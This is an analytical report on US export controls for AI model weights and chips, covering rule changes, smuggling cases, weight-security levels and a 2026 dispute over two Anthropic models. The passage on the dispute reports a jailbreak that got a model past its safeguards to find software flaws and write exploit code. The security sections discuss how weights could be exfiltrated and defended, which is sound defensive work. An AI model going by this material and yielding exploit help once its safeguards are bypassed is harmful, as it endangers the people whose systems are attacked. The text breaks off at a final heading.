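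The argument for the technology link is that a country may attach conditions to what it supplies. Buyers who want American chip technology can accept the conditions or buy something else. This argument is strong for the Norwegian company, which signed a certificate to get its chips. It is weaker for the Brazilian developer, which bought nothing from the United States and promised it nothing. It is weaker still if buyers cannot get comparable chips that are free of US technology, because they then have little real choice.

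Another argument for US jurisdiction over models trained abroad is that it would help prevent evasion. If jurisdiction ended at the border, developers could avoid the control by training in another country, and the control would mostly penalise data centres in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives a similar reason for the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, which is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around US restrictions. This argument is stronger for an American laboratory that moves its training to Norway than for a Brazilian company that was never going to train in the United States.

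The United States has some support in international law, because the territorial principle covers conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. A cyberattack on American hospitals would clearly qualify. Copying weights to a company's own servers in São Paulo only creates a risk that someone will steal them and use them in such an attack. Whether that risk is enough would probably depend on how likely and how serious the harm was, and BIS based its case mainly on how serious it could be.

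US partners and allies protested against the AI Diffusion Rule, as did industry, according to Morrison Foerster. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would abandon the rule, it said the rule had "undermined U.S. diplomatic relations with dozens of countries" by giving them "second-tier status", according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and export controls. A government could object to that ranking without disputing US jurisdiction over foreign-made goods.

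After ECCN 4E091 was removed in November 2026, the foreign direct product rule for weights had nothing left to cover. Morrison Foerster notes, however, that BIS kept the worldwide scope of the rule for chips. The chips in the Norwegian data centre are therefore still subject to US export rules, but a model is no longer subject to them merely because it was trained on those chips.

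## When and why did the US control on weights end?

The US control on weights, ECCN 4E091, stayed in the regulations until November 19, 2026, eighteen months after BIS announced on May 13, 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Between those dates, a US laboratory that sent a controlled model to an Indian company without a licence would have broken a rule that BIS had told its officials not to enforce. Many accounts treat the May 2025 announcement as the end of the control, as in the headline of Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

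### The announcement of May 2025

The announcement came two days before exporters had to start complying with most of the rule. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the agency's head, Jeffery Kessler, called the previous administration's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". BIS promised a regulation to formalise the rescission and, later, a replacement rule. It also issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, the possible consequences of letting US chips train or run Chinese models, and ways to keep chips from being diverted.

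BIS explained why it dropped the rule as a whole but did not mention model weights in the announcement. It argued that the requirements would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with paperwork and damaged relations with the dozens of countries outside the top tier. According to the law firm O'Melveny, BIS saw harm to diplomacy in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe.

It was also unclear whether BIS had rescinded the rule or only begun to. BIS "announced" a rescission on its website but "initiated" one in a PDF dated a day earlier. The Commerce Department later said that it had only begun the process and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations until the process was complete.

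### The replacement that BIS withdrew

For a while it looked possible that part of the rule would survive. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on the federal regulation blog Chemical Facility Security News, quotes the government's spring 2025 rulemaking agenda, in which BIS stated its intention to rescind "portions" of the 2025 changes and issue a more streamlined framework for deploying American AI abroad. The agenda entry did not specify which portions, so BIS might have meant to keep the control on weights.

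BIS sent a final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations on February 26, 2026. On March 13 the office announced that BIS had withdrawn it. Exporters had only the 2025 text and a press release to go by. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear in this period whether parts of the rule that had only codified older BIS guidance still applied. ECCN 4E091 was still on the list but not enforced when the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models by a separate directive in June 2026.

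### The GAO decision

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That act requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rule can take effect, and gives Congress 60 days to disapprove it by a special procedure. If ending enforcement was a rule, BIS could not properly do it by press release alone.

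GAO's decision of May 12, 2026, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (B-337935), treats the planned rescission and the refusal to enforce separately. GAO found that the rescission was not yet ready for review because Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to carry it out. It also found that the refusal to enforce was a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress.

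Most of the legal definition was easy to satisfy. BIS is an agency, and its policy applied to everyone the 2025 rule covered and concerned future conduct. Commerce mainly argued that the announcement was only a first step, and so not "final" under a test used by a federal appeals court in Washington. GAO replied that the test determines when a private party may sue an agency and has no bearing on what Congress may review. The instruction to officials needed no further step to take effect, and GAO pointed out that BIS had not issued it as a draft or asked for comments on it.

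Commerce also argued that it was only using its discretion over enforcement, an argument GAO had accepted in other cases. In 2024, for example, GAO found that the Education Department did not have to submit a twelve-month policy of not penalising people who missed student loan payments. The payments were still due, interest still accrued, and penalties would return when the twelve months ended. In GAO's view, BIS had gone further because it had suspended the requirements themselves, including the requirement to get a licence for weights.

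This distinction is narrower than it first appears, since exporters' duties also remained in the regulations. The agencies differed in what they told the public. The Education Department urged borrowers who could pay to do so, while BIS wrote about the 2025 requirements in the past tense. Commerce had also told GAO that ending enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which GAO cited as evidence that the policy was more than an internal matter.

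Warren had the GAO decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on May 18. The decision did not restart enforcement, because GAO advises Congress and cannot order a department to apply a regulation, but it made exporters' legal position less secure. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still in effect and that BIS had taken no legally valid action to excuse anyone from complying. A developer that had sent weights abroad without a licence was relying on BIS not to resume enforcement.

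### What the November 2026 rule removed and kept

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended the uncertainty with an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before it considers public comments. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule is 132 pages long and that Commerce relied on a 2018 export control law to skip the usual notice. The public can comment until January 19, 2027. BIS says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it.

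According to Gayed (2026), *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, BIS removed ECCN 4E091, the licence requirement for weights, the foreign direct product rule for weights trained abroad, the red flag about training models for foreign customers and the definition of "model weights". It also removed License Exception AIA and the list of partner countries on which the exception depended.

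The standing licence requirement for a whole class of models has ended. Weights trained in the United States are still subject to the EAR as items of US origin, so BIS can require a licence for a named model by sending its developer an "is informed" letter.

BIS had earlier controls on chips, and Morrison Foerster describes the November rule as restoring licence requirements for several groups of countries. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the 2025 restrictions on weights were the first of their kind, so BIS had no earlier weight controls to restore.

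BIS kept two chip provisions from the 2025 rule, a licence exception for manufacturing advanced computing items and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for chips. The worldwide scope matters more here because the main new control in the November rule depends on it. BIS needs jurisdiction over foreign-made chips to control how data centres abroad rent them out.

### From the finished model back to the computing

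Before November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could often rent them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. BIS confirmed that position in 2014. Johnson links the new rule to concern about Megaspeed, the Singapore-based provider, and reported deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China.

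Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence, even though the chips are already installed. The Bureau of Industry and Security will judge applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies, because it did not see the same security threat in them.

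"Significant" means a combined performance score above 12 million, which equals 2,500 chips scoring 4,800 each, or fewer if they are faster. An operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing a customer's work among several sites if the sites are networked to work as one. According to Morrison Foerster, the usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of US content does not apply, so the chips remain controlled even when built into a foreign-made server.

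The limit is low compared with the 2025 threshold for weights. The score is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. At 16 bits, a score of 12 million equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. A cluster with that score would need more than four years at full theoretical speed to reach 10^26 operations. The November rule can therefore affect the training of much smaller models than ECCN 4E091 covered. It can also affect a company that only wants to run a finished model for its users.

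The 2025 control on weights and the November rule often give opposite results. The table compares them as if BIS had enforced both. Each model is closed and above the 2025 threshold, except in the second row.

| Case | Licence for the weights under the 2025 rule? | Licence under the new data-centre control? |
|---|---|---|
| A Shanghai company rents 50,000 chips scoring 4,800 each in Norway and sends the trained weights home | Yes; BIS presumes denial | Yes, for the chips |
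| The same company rents 3,000 of these chips and trains a model with 10^25 operations | No | Yes, for the chips |
| A São Paulo company rents 50,000 of the chips in Norway and sends the weights home | Yes; BIS presumes denial | No |
| A US laboratory sends its weights to an Indian company's data centre in Mumbai | Yes; BIS presumes denial | No |
| A Shanghai company trains a model in Texas and sends the weights home | Yes; BIS presumes denial | Apparently not, because the chips stay in the United States |

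The last row shows a possible gap. The new control covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, none of which happens when an American data centre buys a chip and uses it in the US. In 2025, BIS would have had a second chance to intervene when the weights left Texas.

In every row, US jurisdiction under the new control comes from the chips, and the customer's headquarters determine whether anyone needs a licence. The data centre's location doesn't affect that test, as long as it is abroad. Location does matter in a separate part of the November rule, which requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files reports.

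A headquarters test is hard to evade by opening a foreign subsidiary, because BIS looks at the ultimate parent, but a company can more easily evade it by hiding who that parent is. BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate direct and indirect ownership. It has warned that governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls on the chips they can buy.

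### The case for and against dropping the control

Companies objected mainly to the rule as a whole. According to the law firm Steptoe, several prominent US AI and technology firms publicly criticised it for holding back American business without addressing the security problem. Nextgov reports that Nvidia opposed it as soon as BIS announced it. Gayed attacks the control on weights directly, calling it "central-planning overreach" that pushed allied governments towards non-US suppliers, but he describes those governments as objecting to rationed computing. He was also recommending Nvidia's shares to his readers.

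The burden argument is much weaker for weights than for chips. The rule covered few models, did not restrict hosted access, and let US laboratories copy weights to their own data centres in most of the world without applying for a licence. The remaining burdens were the storage conditions and the lost chance to place copies with companies from non-partner countries.

The diplomatic argument is stronger. The control on weights used the same ranking of countries as the control on chips, and it also restricted what companies in partner countries could do with their own models. BIS might have answered that objection by exempting models from partner countries while still requiring a licence to send American weights to China.

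Critics of the rescission have also focused on chips. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington research institute, argues that the Commerce Department partly suspended controls on sales to Chinese firms when it stopped enforcing the 2025 rule in May of that year. It cites guidance of May 31, 2026, in which Commerce clarified that selling advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China requires a licence, but let firms keep running chips they already had. FDD infers that some American companies had been making such sales illicitly. If the sales were already illegal, though, the fault may lie more with poor enforcement of the remaining controls than with the loss of the 2025 rule.

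When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the control on weights, it argued that a hostile government that cannot get the chips can try to steal the weights instead. That is still the best argument for keeping the control. The November rule makes it harder for such a government to train a model but does nothing about theft. In its summary of the rule, BIS does not explain why stolen weights should worry it less than they did in January 2025.

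A licence requirement does not directly stop theft, so the 2025 control could reduce the risk only by limiting the number of copies abroad and making laboratories guard them well. Now that License Exception AIA is gone, the EAR no longer make guards, alarms and limits on data transfer a condition of storing advanced weights in a foreign data centre.

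## How easily do weights move, compared with the chips that produced them?

Weights are far easier to move than chips. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters fit on a portable drive and can cross a fast connection in less than half an hour, while the chips needed to train it weigh more than 200 tonnes. But the practical difference is smaller than the difference in size suggests, because smugglers have moved very large numbers of chips into China, and someone who steals weights still needs chips to run them.

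### The size of the file

A weights file is about as large as the number of parameters multiplied by the space each one takes up:

file size = parameters × bytes per parameter

If a developer stores each parameter in 16 bits (two bytes), a model with one trillion parameters takes up two trillion bytes, or two terabytes. At 8 bits per parameter, it takes up one terabyte. Developers often run finished models at the lower precision because it requires less memory and usually reduces quality only slightly.

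The transfer time is the size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. One terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits, so sending it over a connection of one gigabit (10^9 bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds.

| Connection speed | One terabyte (8 bits per parameter) | Two terabytes (16 bits per parameter) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 13 minutes | 4 hours 27 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 27 minutes |
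| 100 gigabits per second | 1 minute 20 seconds | 2 minutes 40 seconds |

These are minimum times, since real transfers rarely use a connection's full capacity. Still, many households can buy a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and large data centres have much faster ones.

Someone could also carry the file on a portable drive instead of sending it over a network. Shops sell four-terabyte drives that weigh about 100 grams and fit in a shirt pocket. One of these could hold two copies of the 16-bit version of the model. The model's architecture and code would add very little to the size.

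### The size of the cluster

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that a current training site, OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas, had 824 megawatts of power for its computers in November 2026, roughly the average electricity use of the city of San Diego, and a capital cost of $31.2 billion. The developer Crusoe (2025) designed each of the site's eight buildings for up to 50,000 Nvidia chips, or about 400,000 in total.

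Nvidia's customers install these chips in racks of 72. According to TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like*, one rack weighs 1.36 tonnes and draws 120 kilowatts. If all of Abilene's chips were in racks of that type, the racks alone would weigh about 7,500 tonnes.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the Abilene site third, with about 1,037 megawatts. A site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic ranks higher. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

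It is fairer to compare the weights file with the chips needed to train that model than with a whole site, which a developer can use for many jobs at once. Suppose the developer wants to complete 10^26 operations, the 2025 threshold, in 90 days, uses 16-bit arithmetic and gets 40% of the chips' theoretical speed. Based on Epoch AI's figures for Abilene, the developer would need about 13,000 chips of the kind installed there. They would fill 180 racks weighing about 245 tonnes and draw more than 20 megawatts. At Abilene's cost per chip, they would cost about $1 billion.

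### What it takes to smuggle chips

Smugglers have moved servers in batches, so they have not had to move anything like a complete data centre at once. The documented cases show how many people and companies these shipments involved.

The largest case concerns servers made by the American company Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that a co-founder of the company, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker arranged for a firm in Southeast Asia to pose as the buyer (Department of Justice press release, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, March 2026). The firm bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Many went from the United States to Taiwan and then to the firm, which had a logistics company repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly reached China this way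 within a few weeks in spring 2025.

The front company also had to appear able to use what it bought. Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes false leases for data-centre space and an audit by a "friendly" auditor. The conspirators allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, a surveillance camera recorded the broker and an associate using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and moving them to the dummies.

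*Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the co-founder has pleaded not guilty and the manager remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself.

Smaller schemes used similar methods. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Alan Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty. They had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips with false shipping papers, and money wired from China partly funded the scheme. The Wire China reports that Hsu had first agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips from Lenovo, which told the publication that he had falsified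 his identity and compliance assurances. Prosecutors allege that workers for another man in the same investigation relabeled Nvidia chips with an invented brand at several American warehouses, and that the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. In a separate case in Florida, the alleged front was a property company that had never completed a property deal.

The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced another prosecution in October. The owner of a California technology company allegedly sent servers to China through third countries.

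Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. (The H100 is an older chip, and one of the chips in Abilene is about as fast as two and a half H100s.) The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central assumption is that a quarter is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

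These figures show that the physical weight of chips did not stop smugglers, but it did force them to involve buyers, warehouse workers, freight companies and banks, each of which could leave evidence. Smuggling can also leave traces in national trade statistics. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling.

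A control on chips can be useful even when it only partly works. If smugglers supplied a third of China's computing power, the control may still have kept China from having much more. But a thief needs to steal a model's weights only once, because one complete copy contains the whole model.

### What happens after a loss

When a server disappears, its owner has one fewer, so a count can reveal the loss. For example, Epoch AI quotes press reports that the chip-rental company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference gave investigators a reason to ask where the other 50,000 were, though it doesn't prove that they went to China.

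A count like this cannot reveal the theft of weights, because the thief makes a copy and leaves the developer's own copy in place. The developer may learn of the theft only if it notices the transfer, finds signs of an intruder in its systems, or later comes across the model somewhere else. If the thief runs the model privately, the developer may never come across it.

Weights are also harder to recover than chips. In the investigation that led to Hsu, American authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash. Seizing chips leaves their holder with less computing power, but police who seize a drive containing stolen weights cannot know whether they have the only copy.

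The table compares the weights of the trillion-parameter model with the chips needed to train it.

| | Weights | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One or two terabytes, which fit on a portable drive | About 13,000 chips in racks weighing 245 tonnes |
| Copying | Anyone who has the file can make a perfect copy in minutes or hours | Another chip has to come from one of a few advanced factories |
| Detection | Nothing is missing, so the developer has to notice the transfer or an intrusion | Stock counts, trade records and witnesses can reveal a loss, though smugglers can fake the evidence |
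| Recall after loss | Practically impossible, because other copies may exist | Possible for chips that the authorities can find and seize |
| Suppliers | One developer at first, then everyone who has a copy | A few designers |
| Who can inspect | Mainly the developer and the companies that run its data centres | Manufacturers, customs officers and export officials |

Epoch AI's database of AI chip sales covers chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A government with authority over the most important of these companies can influence most of the supply. The supply of a closed model is even more concentrated, because a single company controls it until the weights first leak.

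Weights are harder to inspect than chips, even when everyone cooperates. An export official who visits a warehouse can open boxes and test whether the servers work, which is why the alleged Supermicro conspirators took such care with their dummies. Large sites are also hard to hide, and Epoch AI estimates their capacity from satellite images of features such as cooling equipment. But a customs officer who finds an encrypted drive can't tell whether it contains an AI model or films. To find out where a developer's weights have gone, an inspector would have to examine the records of the developer's computer systems, with its help.

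### What a thief needs to run the model

How much hardware a thief needs depends mostly on how many people will use the model.

Running the trillion-parameter model for a few users requires modest hardware. GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a product page for a 16-rack system, lists 1,152 chips with a total of 320 terabytes of memory, or about 278 gigabytes per chip. Four of these chips can hold the 8-bit version of the model and eight can hold the 16-bit version, though the model also needs some working memory for each conversation. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, gives a retail rental price of $5 per chip per hour, so eight chips would cost $40 an hour, or about $350,000 a year.

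Suppose instead that the thief wants to offer the model to the public, and that 100 million people each receive 10,000 tokens a day. (A token is a word or a fragment of one.) The model performs about two operations per parameter to produce each token, which is 2 × 10^12 operations here, so the service needs about 2.3 × 10^19 operations per second. SemiAnalysis lists a peak speed of 5 × 10^15 operations per second at 8 bits for each chip. If the chips average a fifth of this speed, the service needs about 23,000 of them, which fill 320 racks. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, gives a rumoured price of $3.7 million to $4 million per rack, so the racks would cost about $1.2 billion.

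This estimate is rough. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the number of chips needed. Long documents from users increase the number, because the model has to process them before it answers. But on the estimate's assumptions, a public service on a national scale would need more chips than the 90-day training run did.

The need for hardware is therefore a real obstacle for a criminal group that wants to sell access to a stolen model, but a much smaller one for a group that wants to use the model itself. It is also a small obstacle for China's government. If Epoch AI is right that 660,000 H100-equivalents were about a third of China's total at the end of 2025, the country had about two million. The hypothetical public service would use about 3% of that. Chip controls limit how widely China could use a stolen American model and how much other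 computing it could do at the same time, but they wouldn't prevent it from using one.

Stolen weights also lose value with time, because the thief receives none of the developer's later improvements. When the developer releases a better model, the thief has to steal again or fall behind. This matters a great deal to a company that hopes to compete for customers, but less for the dangers that BIS described in 2025. A model that can help someone attack a hospital's computers keeps that ability when a newer model appears, although the attack may fail if the hospital has since fixed its software, perhaps with the newer model's help.

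Chips become outdated too, so obsolescence alone does not make weights less worth protecting than hardware. The Decoder reports that by January 2026 the H100 accounted for less than 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the newer B300 brought in most of it.

A better reason for optimism is that only a few developers hold the weights of the most advanced closed models, so a government that wants better protection can deal with each of them directly. Chips of the same importance are spread among many owners. RAND, an American research institute, observes in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that a developer can gather its weights in one place and secure them, while the know-how behind the models is scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and someone can give part of it away in a short conversation.

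Keeping the weights in one place is harder once a model is popular, because each group of chips that answers users needs its own copy in memory. If every rack in the hypothetical public service held one copy, the service would run 320 copies at once, probably in several data centres. The 2025 rule set storage conditions to limit the risk from copies abroad, but a developer faces the same problem in its own country.

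### How developers can guard the files

The standard reference on the subject is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for RAND in 2024. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack a system that holds weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, as Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises. (Irregular is a security company whose head is one of the authors.) They also defined five security levels, which later research has adopted. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes them by the attacks that each can withstand:

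| Level | Attacks that the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Attacks by criminal syndicates or by insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

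The definition of SL5 is more cautious than the others. It requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system would stop such operations. BIS's main fear in 2025 was theft by a hostile government, so SL4 and SL5 matter most for export policy.

Much of the later research uses the size of the file as a defence, as the six-month test in the 2025 rule did. A model's answers are mostly text, which takes up little space, so an operator can limit outgoing data and still serve its users. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that such a limit is appealing because if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that over the network, whatever method they used.

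The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) includes a limit on outgoing data in its guidance for the highest security level. It calls for hardware that physically restricts the flow, so that the limit holds even if an attacker takes over the software or every alarm fails. Operators are also to add monitoring. To avoid slowing legitimate work, they can move data-intensive systems inside the protected area, or process results there and send out only what is necessary. The limit does not stop an insider from walking out with a drive, so a developer also needs physical security and controls on its staff.

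The standard assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and acknowledges that operators need other controls where this is not so. A popular service may come close to breaking this assumption. In the example of 100 million users, the answers add up to about four terabytes of plain text a day, twice the size of the 16-bit weights. If 20 data centres share the work, each sends out 200 gigabytes of legitimate traffic a day, which adds up to the size of the weights in ten days. A limit set just above normal traffic would then delay a thief by much less than six months.

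Compression can help the defender, because text generally compresses much better than weights do. If the operator shrinks answers to a tenth of their size, the ten days become a hundred. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests stricter limits for more capable models. In its proposal, the most capable model sends only very short answers to questions from a weaker model, and the weaker model writes the full text for the user. This would leave little room for theft, but customers might not get everything they paid for. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that weights can be compressed more than people had assumed, so limits need a generous margin. It also recommends marking weights so that a developer can identify a stolen copy.

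Another approach is to check that the outgoing data are the model's answers and nothing else. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes such a scheme to help systems move from SL3 to SL4. It aims to lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years. A longer theft gives the developer more chances to notice it, which matters because copying the weights leaves no missing file to alert the developer afterwards.

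In *Security*, a talk on data-centre security published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker notes that developers do not publicly state which of the five levels they have reached, and so could offer only a personal estimate. The speaker adds that some laboratories still kept weights on researchers' own computers and laptops, although this was becoming less common. A limit on data leaving the data centre does not protect those copies.

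Nobody appears to have reached SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national programme to achieve it, and warns that AI models will make less well-equipped attackers more capable. If that is right, a developer would have to keep improving its security just to stay at the same level.

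## Is letting a foreigner use a hosted model an export of that model?

A customer can use a hosted model without receiving its files. For years BIS had not treated access to hosted software as an export, and the 2025 rule placed no new restriction on API access. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department reversed that position by requiring a licence before any foreign person could use two models made by the US company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It withdrew the requirement 18 days later. Under BIS's earlier interpretations, Commerce was probably wrong to treat access as an export, although it had a better case for some of what it restricted.

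### The letter of June 12

Anthropic had released both models on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against such use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

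Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is informed" letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists the transactions for which the letter required a licence: sending a model out of the United States, moving it between foreign countries, transferring it within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. The requirement was to last until BIS revised or rescinded it. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

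A "foreign person" meant anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, and any organisation incorporated outside the United States. The definition included some of Anthropic's employees. The 2025 rule had avoided this problem by waiving the licence for laboratories' permanent staff.

Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including the Americans whom the letter did not cover. The law firm Spencer Fane reports in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer whose script queried Fable 5 about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m., just over four and a half hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

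### Two accounts of the danger

Both sides agree that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later identified them as researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The two sides disagree about how much the jailbreak mattered.

Rozenshtein summarises the government's account, given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, which made a "cyber weapon" usable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. In his letter, Lutnick described a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey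 Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of the model spreading. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the decision.

Anthropic published its first account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), on the evening of the shutdown. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. After two weeks of joint review, it reported that the jailbreak had led Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities,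 and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. According to the company, nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, no developer could release a new one.

Anthropic's comparison is specific enough for outsiders to repeat, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and only on the cases in the Amazon report. A government worried about foreign intelligence services also has to consider what a skilled team might do with the same weakness over several months. Commerce's letter gave no technical details, so outsiders could not check its reasoning in the same way.

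Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the dispute and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with Sacks's description, although strong safeguards can still have one serious gap.

Anthropic and the US government were already in conflict. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by putting the company on a national security blacklist. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. This gave people reason to suspect a political motive, but it does not show whether the risk was real.

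### How Commerce lifted the requirement

Lutnick relaxed the requirement on June 26 in a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. The change covered more than 100 US institutions, according to Daring Fireball's *White House Grants Access to Anthropic's Mythos Model to 100+ U.S. Institutions* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

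Fable 5 stayed under the full requirement, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This order makes sense only because the government knew who would use that version.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models. According to his letter, Anthropic committed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce could require a licence again "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

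Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. The company promised the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other partners could have Mythos 5, although it no longer needed a licence to add them.

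The letter still had some effect after it was withdrawn. An executive order of June 2 had invited developers to show the government their models up to 30 days before release, but expressly stated that it did not create mandatory licensing. When asked in July what would make the next laboratory cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models if they didn't cooperate.

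### The weights as the controlled technology

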